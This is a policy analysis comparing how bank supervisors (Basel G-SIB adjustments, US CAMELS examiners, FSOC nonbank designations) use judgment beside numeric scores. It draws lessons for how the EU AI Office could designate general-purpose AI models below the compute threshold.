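| It handles dollar payments for banks in 20 countries, and most of them have no other provider | Up into bucket 1 | The payments indicator measures value and not how hard the bank is to replace |
| It has agreed to buy a bank that scores 30, and the purchase closes in March | Up into bucket 1 | Year-end data miss a major restructuring |
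| It sold most of its derivatives business in January | Down, if its score is above a boundary | Year-end data overstate its impact |
| Recent losses have made it more likely to fail | None | The method measures the impact of failure |
| Its home country is good at closing failing banks | None | The quality of a country's system is excluded |
| Several senior supervisors feel it is too important to leave out | None | Nobody can verify the claim |

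The payments evidence is probably the strongest reason for moving the bank up. A supervisor could count the banks that depend on it, ask each how long it would need to switch, and let other supervisors check the answers. The purchase is easier to document, but supervisors might prefer to wait a year for the score to reflect it.

At 128, the bank does not need a downward adjustment. If it had scored 131, its home supervisor could argue that the derivatives sale should bring it below the cut-off. But the chapter expressly allows judgment to add a bank below the cut-off and is less explicit about removing one above it. The supervisor would have a better chance of moving a bank that scored 231 from bucket 2 to bucket 1.

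### How supervisors have used judgment

The published results include any judgment adjustments. The Basel Committee warns that a bank may be in a bucket even though its score is above or below the relevant threshold. An outsider can find such a mismatch by comparing the scores on the Committee's dashboard with the list, but can't learn the reason for it that way. When the Committee announced the additional details it published with the 2025 list, it mentioned the global totals, each bank's indicators, the cut-off and the bucket thresholds, but not reasons for individual adjustments.

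The brief explanations published with the lists don't show which bucket changes came from the formula and which, if any, came from supervisors' judgment. The 2025 and 2026 lists had the same 29 banks. In 2025, Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up a bucket and Deutsche Bank moved down, which the FSB (2025) attributed largely to changes in the complexity of banks' activities. In 2026, BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2 to 3 and MUFG moved down from 2 to 1. According to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), the FSB again named complexity as the main influence.

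The best-documented use of judgment concerns a group of banks in the European banking union, whose member countries share arrangements for supervising banks and handling their failure. Members argued that a French bank's loans in Italy, for example, should no longer count as fully cross-border. The Basel Committee (2022) agreed to recognise the union's progress through supervisory judgment, and the FSB's *2022 list of global systemically important banks* (2022) repeated this explanation.

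For each G-SIB with headquarters in the banking union, authorities calculate a parallel score. Let S be the ordinary score and D the score if all exposures within the union counted as domestic. The parallel score recognises 66% of the difference:

parallel score = S − 0.66 × (S − D).

If S is 345 and D is 300, the parallel score is about 315, and the bank moves from bucket 3 to bucket 2. With risk-weighted assets of €700 billion, it would need €3.5 billion less capital under the G-SIB rules.

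The adjustment can lower a bank's bucket but cannot remove the bank from the list. In an analysis reproduced in Finadium's *Fitch*, the rating agency Fitch named Groupe BPCE, UniCredit and ING as banks whose reduced parallel scores might fall below the cut-off. They would have remained on the list, so their buckets would no longer match those scores.

This use of judgment fits poorly with the Committee's own principles. They allow judgment only in exceptional cases, but authorities apply the same formula to a whole group of banks, which is hard to call exceptional. The principles also exclude views on the quality of a jurisdiction's policy and resolution framework, yet this adjustment rewards progress in a region's institutions.

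The Committee had a reasonable answer on substance. Cross-border activity counts in the score partly because a failure is harder to manage across several countries, and the banking union's shared institutions should make that easier. The methodology also says the Committee will review structural changes in the banking union as they happen. But that passage is about revising the method, which normally involves public consultation. The Committee's announcement also doesn't explain the 66% figure, which looks more like a compromise than a measurement.

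The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest US banks, objected in *The unlevel playing field gets even steeper* that nobody had published a detailed proposal for comment. The objection is fair, even though the Forum's members compete with the European banks. Three US senators made a similar complaint in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim, Blunt Rochester Call for Fed Vice Chair to Oppose European* (2025). They added that Europe still had no unified deposit insurance and that the FSB decided each November whether to renew the treatment for another year.

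An exception that authorities renew every year is effectively a rule, and the Committee should treat it as one. In November, Mok (2026) reported in *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas’ cross-border G-Sib activity* that the new consultation could make the European treatment permanent. The consultation would at least let critics respond to a written proposal before the Committee decides.

### The European Union's version

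The EU has its own judgment clause in the Capital Requirements Directive, its main law on bank supervision. Article 131(10) lets a national authority move a global bank to a higher bucket or designate one whose score is below the cut-off. The authority can also move a bank to a lower bucket, but only based on an additional score that takes the banking union into account.

An authority that designates a bank scoring below the cut-off must send a detailed written statement of its reasons to the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors. The EBA can then examine those reasons, but the requirement doesn't by itself make them public.

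National authorities also designate banks that matter mainly to their own country or to the EU, and they have more room for judgment in doing so. Under EBA guidelines, a bank normally qualifies with a score of 350, based on its share of the national banking system. An authority can set this cut-off from 275 to 425, and can designate banks below it after a further assessment. This flexibility makes sense because banking systems differ so much. A savings bank with a small share of national assets may hold most of the deposits in one region, and the national authority is more likely to know this than the Basel Committee.

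The domestic designation can also cancel the benefit of a lower global bucket, because a bank with both buffers has to meet only the higher one. BNP Paribas (2026) announced that its domestic buffer would be 1.75% from January 2027 and 2% from January 2028. Its global buffer for 2027 is 1.5%, so the domestic one applies. In 2028 both will be 2%, so the move to global bucket 3 will not require a larger buffer than the domestic designation already does. The move still affects the bank's leverage requirement, which compares capital with total exposures without weighting them by risk. BNP Paribas expects that requirement to rise from 3.85% to 4.10%, if the other parts stay the same and it keeps its classification in 2027.

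### What an AI authority could copy

The Basel method handles disagreement between supervisors well because they start from the same number, several of them know the bank, and those with an obvious interest in the result face a higher burden of proof. It is much weaker at explaining decisions to outsiders. A bank's competitors can recalculate its score from public data but may never learn why supervisors departed from it. The lack of published reasons also makes it harder to judge whether the departures were correct.

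An AI authority could follow the same order of steps even without an agreed score. For the distilled model in the earlier examples, the AI Office could record the results of a standard set of tests before anyone discusses the company. Officials who want a different result would then have to identify the evidence for it.

The AI Office could also list in advance the arguments it will not accept. The Basel principle about impact needs adapting, because how easily people can misuse a model is part of the danger it poses. But the Office could exclude arguments based on the company's reputation, nationality or promises to behave well, which are weak evidence of what the model can do. The materiality rule would also save time, because the Office would not have to settle whether a model has 3 million or 4 million users if the decision would be the same.

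The unequal burden of proof would also be worth adapting. The Commission may be tempted to spare a European company or to designate a foreign competitor, so a proposal to do either could require a second review by officials outside the team that made it.

Other parts of the design are harder to transfer. Basel supervisors review one another's proposals, and several of them may supervise the same bank. The AI Office has no equivalent peers. The scientific panel could review its work, but the Commission appoints the panel's members. A score based on global shares would also need comparable data from companies around the world, including many that the Office has no reason to investigate.

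The Basel calendar, like the ESRB's, is too slow for AI. BNP Paribas's new requirement is based on data from the end of 2025, appeared in a list in November 2026 and takes effect in January 2028.

An AI authority should be most reluctant to copy the Basel method's high bar for judgment. The bar makes sense for banks because 13 indicators already measure many aspects of a bank's impact, so a supervisor who disagrees with all of them is probably wrong. The compute threshold measures only one input to a model's training, and it would have missed DeepSeek-V3 while catching a weaker model. If the Commission allowed designation below the threshold only in rare cases, it would be trusting the compute count more than the evidence justifies.

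A better rule would require more evidence to depart from a number the more reliable that number is. The AI Office could require strong evidence to depart from a recent, well-run set of capability tests, and much less to depart from a compute figure. It should also publish a short reason for each departure, with the original result next to the final one. If the same reason appeared for a third or fourth model, the Office would know it needed a new rule.

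## Checking whether supervisors' judgment improves on the numbers

The Basel Committee publishes too little about its overrides for outsiders to check whether they were right. American bank examinations provide better evidence, because economists have compared examiners' confidential ratings with formulas and with what later happened to the banks.

Examiners visit a bank, read its internal documents, review its loans and meet its managers. They then give it a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The letters stand for capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners rate each of these separately and decide for themselves how much each counts in the overall rating.

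### What examiners learn from inspections

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) is the largest recent test. It uses more than 200,000 examinations of about 10,000 US banks from 2000 to 2023, when around 550 banks failed. It compares supervisors' ratings with a statistical model based on public data about each bank's income, funding and loan growth.

The table shows how well each method predicted failures in data the researchers had not used to fit it. Each figure is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen failing bank as riskier than a randomly chosen surviving one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

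| When the bank fails | Examiners' ratings | Public financial data | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| In two to three years | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
| In four to five years | 0.656 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

Examiners did slightly better than the model over one year and clearly worse over longer periods. One reason is that they barely marked down banks with fast-growing lending, although those banks were the most likely to fail within five years. Correia and colleagues suggest that examiners may overlook such risks in good times or hesitate to restrict a bank that looks healthy.

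Combining the two methods helped even over one year, though the table does not show this. If supervisors flagged the riskiest banks until they had caught a tenth of the coming failures, about 28% of their flags would be correct using ratings alone, 30% using financial data alone, and 50% using both. The examiners evidently knew something that the accounts did not yet show.

Even an accurate method produces many false alarms when failures are rare. The ratings could identify about 75% of failures a year ahead while wrongly flagging just under 1% of the other cases. Only 0.29% of cases ended in failure, so among 100,000 cases, supervisors would catch about 218 of 290 failures and might raise nearly 1,000 false alarms.

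Tomy (2026), in a discussion of this research, considers predicting failure one year ahead an easy test. The Altman Z-score, a formula based on accounting ratios, already predicts bankruptcy a year ahead with 95% accuracy. Examiners may also give a rating of 5 only once everyone can see that the bank is failing. Since supervisors usually decide when to close a bank, a bad rating partly predicts their own decision.

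The comparison is also slightly unfair to examiners, because they improve the data that the formula uses. Correia and colleagues found that banks were much more likely to correct their published accounts just after an examination. Without these examinations, the formula might perform worse.

Older studies found a similar short-lived advantage for supervisors. *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) compared supervisors' assessments of large US bank holding companies with stock and bond market indicators from 1989 to 1992. Supervisors were generally less accurate than the market indicators at predicting changes in performance, except when they had recently inspected the bank. *A CAMEL rating's shelf life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995) tested how well ratings distinguished banks that would fail from those that would survive. If examiners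 had not visited for more than two quarters, a model using public accounts was usually more accurate than the rating, because it could be updated for every bank every quarter.

Peek, Rosengren and Tootell (1999), in *Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?*, found that confidential supervisory information could also have improved the Federal Reserve staff's economic forecasts, including those for inflation and unemployment. Information about troubled banks that never failed was useful too, so the benefit didn't come only from failures that the public would soon hear about. This is good evidence that supervisors have valuable information, but it doesn't show that they weigh it well.

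### Why the same bank gets different ratings

Many state-chartered banks in the US alternate between federal and state examiners, usually every 12 or 18 months, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) made this comparison for banks with assets below $10 billion. The examinations took place from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. *Inconsistent Regulators* found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, and that state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often.

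The state examiners' leniency was probably a mistake in many cases, because banks they treated more leniently were more likely to get into severe trouble later. The researchers attributed the difference to the states' concern for their local economies and to differences in staff and money. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

Individual examiners also differ. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, studied 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners from 1998 to early 2020. Regulators rotate these examiners among the banks in a state, so no examiner should systematically get worse banks. If one examiner is consistently tougher, the difference probably comes from the examiner rather than the banks.

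The researchers estimated that, at each examination, a bank deserving a 2 had a 4.2% chance of getting a 3 or worse and a 5.0% chance of getting a 1 because of who examined it. The first error brings unnecessary restrictions and the second lets a bank escape attention, so they don't cancel out. A rating one point tougher because of the examiner led banks to raise their main capital ratio by 1.8 percentage points and cut loan growth by almost 10 points within a year.

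Much of the disagreement came from how examiners combined the parts of the rating. On average, management quality determined 49% of the overall rating, although it is one of the hardest parts to predict from a bank's figures. Examiners also gave different weights to more objective parts such as capital, so two examiners could agree on all six parts and still give the bank different overall ratings.

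The part of a rating that public data couldn't explain still helped to predict bad loans in the next quarter, and the actual ratings predicted them better than a simple formula did. The findings therefore don't mean that the authorities should replace examiners with a formula. But the examiners who departed furthest from the expected ratings were no more accurate than their colleagues. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with management weighted at 29%, the new ratings predicted loan problems slightly better than the originals. They were worse at predicting the next examiner's rating, perhaps because that examiner had seen the original.

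A more sophisticated formula is harder for examiners to beat. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the study, found that machine-learning models outperformed the examiners' ratings at narrow forecasting tasks but couldn't reproduce their overall assessments.

### Experts who overrule a formula

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better than the experts in 63 studies, about equally well in 65, and worse in eight. Their advantage was larger when the experts had interviewed the person, which suggests that extra information can make a prediction worse if the expert gives it too much weight. Bank examiners who rely heavily on meetings with managers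 may have the same problem.

Fewer studies directly examine people who see a formula's result and then overrule it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers overruled algorithmic recommendations even when they had no better information.

At the European Central Bank, supervisors start with an automatic score for each bank and can adjust it within a set range. *Comments on the paper by Sumit Agarwal, Bernardo Morais, Amit Seru* (Buch, 2025) summarises ECB research on these adjustments. Supervisors adjust the overall score often and tend to react to the same signals, such as problems in commercial property. They also sometimes stop a bank's strengths from offsetting a serious weakness, which a simple average would allow. The adjustments are therefore not random, but they could still be inaccurate. They also smooth out changes in the automatic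 score, which is useful if the changes are temporary but harmful if the bank is really getting worse.

### When judgment helps

These findings are compatible because the experts had different kinds of information. An examiner who has recently done an inspection has facts that a formula lacks, while one who only weighs the same facts differently mostly adds personal taste.

A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Let V be a formula's average squared error, I the reduction in that error from an assessor's private information, and N the error added by the assessor's personal inconsistency. If these errors are independent, the assessor's average squared error is

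V − I + N.

Judgment improves on the formula only when assessors' extra information removes more error than their inconsistency adds. Suppose a formula estimates a model's capability with a typical error of 10 points, or a squared error of 100. Private test results reduce the squared error by 20, but one assessor's inconsistency adds 36, for a total of 116, which is worse than the formula. If three assessors work independently and the authority averages their estimates, inconsistency adds only 12 and the total falls to 92, which is better than the formula. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all three share.

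*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that examiners depart from formulas partly because they have private information. It examines ratings of US bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. A model using previous ratings, financial data and market data explained 70–80% of the variation, and ratings differed more from the model's predictions when examiners had more access to private information. However, as Tomy points out, the unexplained variation also includes chance and public facts that the model omitted.

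Assessors also can't learn which private facts matter unless they find out whether their past judgments were right. None of these studies isolates the effect of such feedback, but bank examiners probably get little of it. There were 550 failures in 200,000 examinations, or roughly one per 360, and the lead examiners in *Noisy Experts?* had led an average of six examinations in the sample.

### Private evidence without a record of outcomes

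The AI Office could have an information advantage if it uses its powers to obtain unpublished results and test models. If officials privately tested the distilled model from the earlier examples for cyberattack skills, with its safeguards removed, they would learn something that no public benchmark shows.

But the two assessors in the earlier worked example agreed on every fact and disagreed about whether general ability or cybersecurity should count more. Disagreements like this made bank ratings inconsistent. The Office should set the weights before it sees the results, and use case-by-case judgment only for new facts. It should be especially cautious about impressions from friendly meetings with a provider.

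Getting feedback on supervisors' judgment is harder, because no model below the threshold appears to have been designated yet. Even after several designations, the results would be hard to interpret. If a designated model caused no harm for a year, the designation might have been unnecessary, or the extra duties might have prevented harm. Designated models could also look more dangerous than others simply because their providers have to report serious incidents.

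The Office can get faster and fairer feedback by measuring results the same way for both groups. It could check whether a model still matched the reference model on new tests six months later, or whether outside testers reproduced a dangerous capability. These results show whether officials understood the model, though not whether designation prevented harm.

### Four checks on the AI Office's judgment

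At least three officials should assess each model independently before they discuss it. Each would write down a decision, the main reason for it and the probability that the model matches the most advanced ones. The Office should keep these first answers even if the group later agrees. If the probabilities were 20%, 55% and 90%, the final decision would depend heavily on who ran the meeting, so the officials should find out which fact they disagree about, or how much weight each gives it.

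Every decision should also include a written forecast that someone can later mark right or wrong. "The model may pose significant risks" is useless for this purpose. A better forecast would be: "There is an 80% chance that the model will score within five points of the reference model on the new cybersecurity tests by 1 June." The Office can score it with

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The Office should make the same forecasts for models it decides not to designate, and compare them with forecasts from a simple formula. Several forecasts per model would help, because a handful of decisions a year would take too long to reveal a pattern.

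Once a year, a second team should reassess a sample of old files without seeing the company's name or the original decision. The sample should consist mainly of close cases, because two teams that each reject 90% of all models would agree 82% of the time even if they chose which ones to reject at random. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If the teams disagree on four of 20 files, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The ECB has a related safeguard, in which staff independent of day-to-day supervision compare proposed results across banks to find outliers.

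The Office should log every departure from its numeric tests, with the reason and a date for checking it. The log should separate departures based on new evidence from those that weigh existing evidence differently, as in these two invented entries.

| Item | Departure based on new evidence | Departure based on new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric result | Below the reference model | Below the reference model |
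| Final decision | Designate | Designate |
| Reason | Private tests found much stronger cyberattack skills without safeguards | Officials decided that coding tests should count twice as much |
| What the Office should do | Let a second team repeat the private tests | Apply the new weights to every similar model before deciding |
| Forecast to check | 75% chance that outside testers reproduce the result within six months | 60% chance that the new weights predict later cybersecurity results better than the old ones |

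The log should also include cases where officials considered a departure and decided against it. If their departures based on new weights prove less accurate than the original numbers, the Office should stop making them, even if officials still find them convincing.

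## Designating a named firm on qualitative grounds: the US record from 2011 to 2026

FSOC, the US council of financial regulators, can place a nonbank company, such as an insurer or a large lender, under Federal Reserve supervision. Congress gave it this power in section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis. FSOC has no score to start from when it makes this decision, whereas the Basel Committee starts with a score that supervisors can dispute. FSOC designated four companies in 2013 and 2014. None is still designated, and FSOC has since rewritten its guidance twice and proposed a third rewrite.

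### The power in section 113

FSOC can designate a company if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. It can also designate a company, even a healthy one, if the nature, size, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of its activities could threaten that stability. FSOC used the first ground in all four cases.

The Act lists ten factors that FSOC must consider for a US company:

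- its leverage (how much it relies on borrowed money)
- its off-balance-sheet exposures
- its dealings with other large financial firms
- its importance as a source of credit for households, businesses and local governments
- its importance as a source of credit for low-income and minority communities
- whether it owns its assets or manages them for others
- the nature, scale and mix of its activities
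- how closely other regulators already supervise it
- its financial assets
- its liabilities, including short-term debt

FSOC can add any other risk-related factor it considers appropriate. Like Annex XIII of the AI Act, the list has no weights and no minimum score.

A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, and the Treasury Secretary must be one of them. That is seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled. FSOC votes first on a proposed designation. The company can then request a private hearing before the final vote, and can challenge the final decision in federal court. FSOC must review each designation at least once a year and rescind it if the company no longer meets either ground.

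### The 2012 process and its numbers

FSOC consulted on its approach in 2011 and issued a final rule on 11 April 2012, according to the Federal Register (2023). The guidance attached to the rule set out three stages. In the first, FSOC looked for companies with at least $50 billion in total assets that also met at least one of five other triggers:

| Trigger | Level |
|---|---|
| Credit default swaps (insurance against default) written on the company's debt | $30 billion |
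| Derivative liabilities | $3.5 billion |
| Total debt | $20 billion |
| Assets compared with equity | 15 to 1 |
| Debt due within a year, as a share of assets | 10% |

A lender with $60 billion in assets and $4 billion in equity would have met the test, because its assets were exactly 15 times its equity. In the second stage, FSOC studied the company using public information and data from its regulators. In the third, it asked the company for confidential information and decided whether to propose a designation.

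These numbers had much weaker legal effects than the AI Act's compute threshold. A company that met them was not presumed to be dangerous and did not have to notify anyone. FSOC used them only to decide which companies to examine first, and it reserved the right to examine any nonbank financial company whatever its figures. The guidance therefore gave smaller companies some reassurance but no safe harbour.

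Companies complained that they could reach the second stage without knowing it. In February 2015, after it had already made all four designations, FSOC adopted supplemental procedures that gave companies earlier notice and more contact with its staff.

### The four designations

| Company | Final vote | Main theory of harm | How the designation ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013, no dissent | Losses for its many creditors, and forced asset sales if policyholders withdrew their money | FSOC rescinded it in September 2017 by six votes to three |
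| GE Capital | July 2013, no dissent | A loss of short-term funding, with losses for money market funds and less credit for businesses | FSOC rescinded it in June 2016 after the company had shrunk |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013, seven to two | Mass withdrawals by policyholders, leading to forced asset sales | FSOC rescinded it in October 2018 without dissent |
| MetLife | December 2014, nine to one | Losses for creditors, and forced asset sales to pay policyholders and lenders | A federal court rescinded it in March 2016 |

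AIG was the easiest case, because the US government had committed about $182 billion to rescue it in the crisis. GE Capital, General Electric's lending business, had financed long-term loans partly with commercial paper, short-term debt that it had to keep replacing. When the commercial paper market froze in 2008, GE Capital also needed government help, in the form of guarantees for its new debt. In both cases FSOC could point to a chain of events that had already partly happened.

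The theory was more speculative for Prudential. Life insurance customers can often cash in their policies, but they may pay a penalty, lose a tax benefit or give up cover they couldn't easily replace. FSOC nevertheless considered what would happen if many of them withdrew at once and Prudential had to sell bonds quickly to pay them. Roy Woodall, FSOC's independent member with insurance expertise, voted against the designation. He objected that the scenario required a sudden run on all of Prudential's insurance companies at once, and that state regulators would have intervened. Edward DeMarco, acting head of the housing finance regulator, also voted against. John Huff, who represented state insurance regulators and had no vote, complained that FSOC was applying banking ideas to insurance.

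Woodall cast the only vote against designating MetLife, again because he found the scenario implausible. Adam Hamm, Huff's successor, objected too. So the members who knew most about insurance opposed both decisions. Their opposition should have worried the majority, although specialists can be too attached to the regulatory system they come from. Woodall was evidently willing to designate an insurer, since he had not dissented on AIG.

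The designations also ended for different reasons. GE Capital is the clearest success for annual review. FSOC ended its designation after the company sold businesses, cut its total assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term funding. The designation added to General Electric's commercial reasons for the sales.

AIG had sold its aircraft-leasing and mortgage-insurance businesses, but three FSOC members thought it had not changed enough. Prudential's release is the hardest to explain by changes at the company, because its total assets had grown from about $700 billion in 2012 to more than $800 billion by the end of 2017. FSOC relied partly on new analysis for its decision, covering how policyholders would behave and how quickly the company would have to sell assets. If that analysis was right, the original designation had probably been a mistake.

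### What the court found missing in the MetLife decision

MetLife sued in January 2015, and Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington ruled in its favour on 30 March 2016. She found three problems with FSOC's reasoning, but did not find that MetLife was harmless.

FSOC had not followed its own 2012 guidance, which divided the factors into those about the damage a company's failure would cause and those about its vulnerability to failure. In MetLife's case, FSOC assumed that the company would fail and examined only the damage. An agency can change its approach if it acknowledges and explains the change, but FSOC insisted that it had changed nothing.

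FSOC had also not shown how the losses would damage the economy. It added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife, but did not estimate how much they would lose or whether those losses would seriously weaken them. For example, a bank with $2 billion at stake might recover $1.8 billion and easily absorb the $200 million loss.

Finally, FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The judge thought FSOC could not reasonably decide whether designation was appropriate while ignoring the cost, particularly since heavy costs might weaken the company.

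The government appealed, but both sides dropped the case in January 2018, so no higher court decided whether she was right. Of her three criticisms, the one about cost is the most debatable. Section 113 doesn't mention cost, and a company can be a threat however expensive it is to supervise. The other two would apply to almost any designation under any law.

### Four versions of the guidance

FSOC voted unanimously on 25 March 2026 to propose its latest guidance. The proposal (Federal Register, 2026) would restore most of the 2019 guidance, which FSOC replaced in 2023.

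| Question | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must FSOC try to regulate the activity first? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it assess how likely the company is to fail? | Guidance listed vulnerability, but FSOC assumed failure | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must the benefits justify the costs? | No | Yes | No | Yes, including costs to economic growth and security |
| What counts as a "threat"? | Impairment of the financial system that does "significant damage" to the economy | "Severe damage" | Conditions that could "substantially impair" the system's support for the economy | "Severe damage" |
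| Can the company fix the problem first? | No separate step | Yes, after early talks with FSOC | Yes, after early talks with FSOC | FSOC names possible steps and generally expects a fix within 180 days |

Under the activities-based approach in the first row, FSOC looks for a risky practice across the market and asks existing regulators to deal with it before it considers a named company. The 2026 version would also let FSOC notify a regulator of a risk in writing and request a written answer by a set date, much like the ESRB's "act or explain".

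FSOC dropped the numeric triggers in 2019 and reduced the process to two stages. The 2026 proposal keeps this structure. A company would receive notice at least 60 days before FSOC votes on whether to begin an in-depth review, and could ask for a list of the main public sources FSOC was using. These protections are sensible and place little burden on FSOC.

Under the new meaning of "threat", FSOC would be able to designate a company only for a threat of "severe" damage to the economy. It could act through other regulators on a "risk" that might do "significant" damage. FSOC gives no figure for either word, so a loss of 1% of national output could probably count as either, depending on who was voting.

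The proposal also adds impediments to economic growth and economic security to the list of vulnerabilities, and treats burdensome regulation as one possible source of financial risk. It removes "destabilizing activities" because FSOC considers that category poorly defined and circular. The new category is at least as vague, because almost any costly rule could count as an impediment to growth, including the supervision that follows designation.

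The law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concluded that the proposal would make designation more clearly a last resort but might bring more regulatory attention to whole markets. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* similarly described a high bar for designating individual firms.

FSOC does not appear to have finalized the proposal by early December 2026. Comments closed on 14 May. On 15 July, members heard a summary of them and planned to keep working on a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the 29 September meeting, mentions votes on a budget and minutes but none on the guidance. The 2023 version therefore still applies. It isn't binding, but after the MetLife ruling FSOC would be unwise to depart from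 it without explaining why.

### How the answer depends on the chance of failure

Suppose that the failure of an invented insurer would cost the US economy $200 billion, and that Federal Reserve supervision would prevent a quarter of the expected damage, either by making failure less likely or by making it less harmful. Supervision costs the company and its customers $300 million a year. If q is the chance that the insurer fails in a given year without designation, the annual benefit is

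q × 0.25 × $200 billion = q × $50 billion.

Designation breaks even when q is 0.6%, or about one failure in 167 years.

| Assumed chance of failure each year | Annual benefit | Annual cost | Designate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $100 million | $300 million | No |
| 0.4% | $200 million | $300 million | No |
| 0.8% | $400 million | $300 million | Yes |
| 100% (failure assumed) | $50 billion | $300 million | Yes |

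The last row shows the problem with assuming that a company will fail, as FSOC did for MetLife. Even if the damage estimate were a hundred times too high, the benefit would still be $500 million and the insurer would still pass the test. Nearly every large company would pass under that assumption, so the test wouldn't help FSOC choose between them.

FSOC could rarely tell an annual failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.8%. If it studied 50 similar insurers over 20 years, it would expect four failures at the lower rate and eight at the higher one, so six failures would be consistent with either. Examiners' ratings of American banks also became much less accurate when used to predict failures several years ahead.

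The 2026 proposal would have FSOC assess the chance of failure while assuming a period of financial stress and a weak economy. This is reasonable, because failures in a crisis do the most harm, but it makes the arithmetic easy to get wrong. Suppose a crisis comes in one year out of 20, and the insurer has an 8% chance of failing in a crisis year and 0.1% in any other year. Its average chance of failure is then

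0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.5%,

which gives a benefit of about $248 million and no designation. An official who put the 8% straight into the formula would get $4 billion. On the other hand, if a failure during a crisis would cost $300 billion instead of $200 billion, the correct benefit rises to about $348 million and the answer changes again. Both results are sensitive to figures that nobody knows well.

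The proposal partly reflects this. FSOC would not have to find that failure was reasonably likely, and it could consider benefits and costs that it couldn't express in money if it explained why. It would have to estimate the cost of Federal Reserve standards before the Federal Reserve had written them. For companies that resemble banks, it might base the estimate on the rules for banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

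FSOC has good reason not to publish any estimate of a firm's chance of failure. If it announced that an insurer had a high chance of failing, customers and lenders might leave and cause the failure. FSOC might also wait for clear signs of trouble, by which time supervision would come too late. Publishing a range for the break-even probability would avoid some of these problems. FSOC could write that designation was worthwhile if the annual chance of failure was above 0.6%, and explain why it thought the true figure was probably higher, without claiming to know it.

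### Political swings or better analysis

The timing makes the changes look political. FSOC issued the 2012 guidance under President Obama, replaced it under Trump, reversed most of the changes under Biden, and proposed to restore them after Trump returned. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* notes that the three previous administrations alternated between making designation harder and easier. Congress did not amend the two grounds for designation during this period. The council's members did change, and the Treasury Secretary's veto lets each new administration stop designations even before it rewrites the guidance.

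One Council member, the chair of the US securities regulator (the SEC), has also objected to the power itself. The chair's statement (SEC, 2025) called nonbank designation misguided from the start and warned that it could become a "weapon for an activist Council". A better cost-benefit method would not address that objection.

The proposal's economic analysis adds to the suspicion. FSOC would require itself to quantify the benefits and costs of a designation where possible, but it doesn't quantify them for the new guidance. It concludes that the benefits would justify the costs, while admitting that the changes could delay action against a company that needed to be designated. It also cites no wrong designation caused by the 2023 guidance, because there were none.

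But several of the criticisms came before the change of government. Woodall, an Obama appointee, objected to the insurance scenarios in 2013 and 2014. The court ruled against FSOC in March 2016, and FSOC released GE Capital three months later. Janet Yellen, whom Obama had chosen to lead the Federal Reserve, voted with the Trump administration to release AIG. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) considers the proposed tests of cost and likelihood consistent with the MetLife ruling. Officials who restored those tests could reasonably say they were correcting a mistake.

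The ICI's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), a statement from the investment fund industry, welcomed the proposal. In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, three advocacy groups opposed it because it would make risky firms harder to designate. These are roughly the positions one would expect from each side, so neither is much evidence about the quality of the analysis.

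The tests of likelihood and cost seem to address real weaknesses in the decision to designate MetLife, even if the law does not clearly require them. The higher standard of "severe" damage and the new concern with economic growth do not seem to, because the court objected to missing reasoning, not to a low standard. A wish to designate fewer companies better explains these two changes.

The swings have also had little effect on designations. FSOC has not designated a nonbank company since MetLife, even while the more permissive 2023 guidance was in force. The inspectors general who audit FSOC found that its designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC told them that no company had been selected for designation and that other committees were monitoring risks.

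The same report, CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), was meant to assess whether the 2023 guidance was good enough to deal with threats to the financial system. The auditors declined to reach a conclusion because FSOC was about to change the guidance. If each administration replaces the method before anyone has tested it, FSOC never learns which version works.

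### Lessons for an AI designation file

An AI designation is likely to resemble the Prudential and MetLife cases more than AIG's, because officials will be arguing about a disaster that hasn't happened. The file should therefore describe the path from the model to the harm one step at a time. For the distilled model in the earlier examples, it could set out four claims:

1. The model can find and exploit weaknesses in software that hospitals use.
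2. People without expert skills can make it do so despite its safeguards.
3. It would help them substantially more than the tools they already have.
4. Hospitals in several EU countries could not fix the weaknesses in time.

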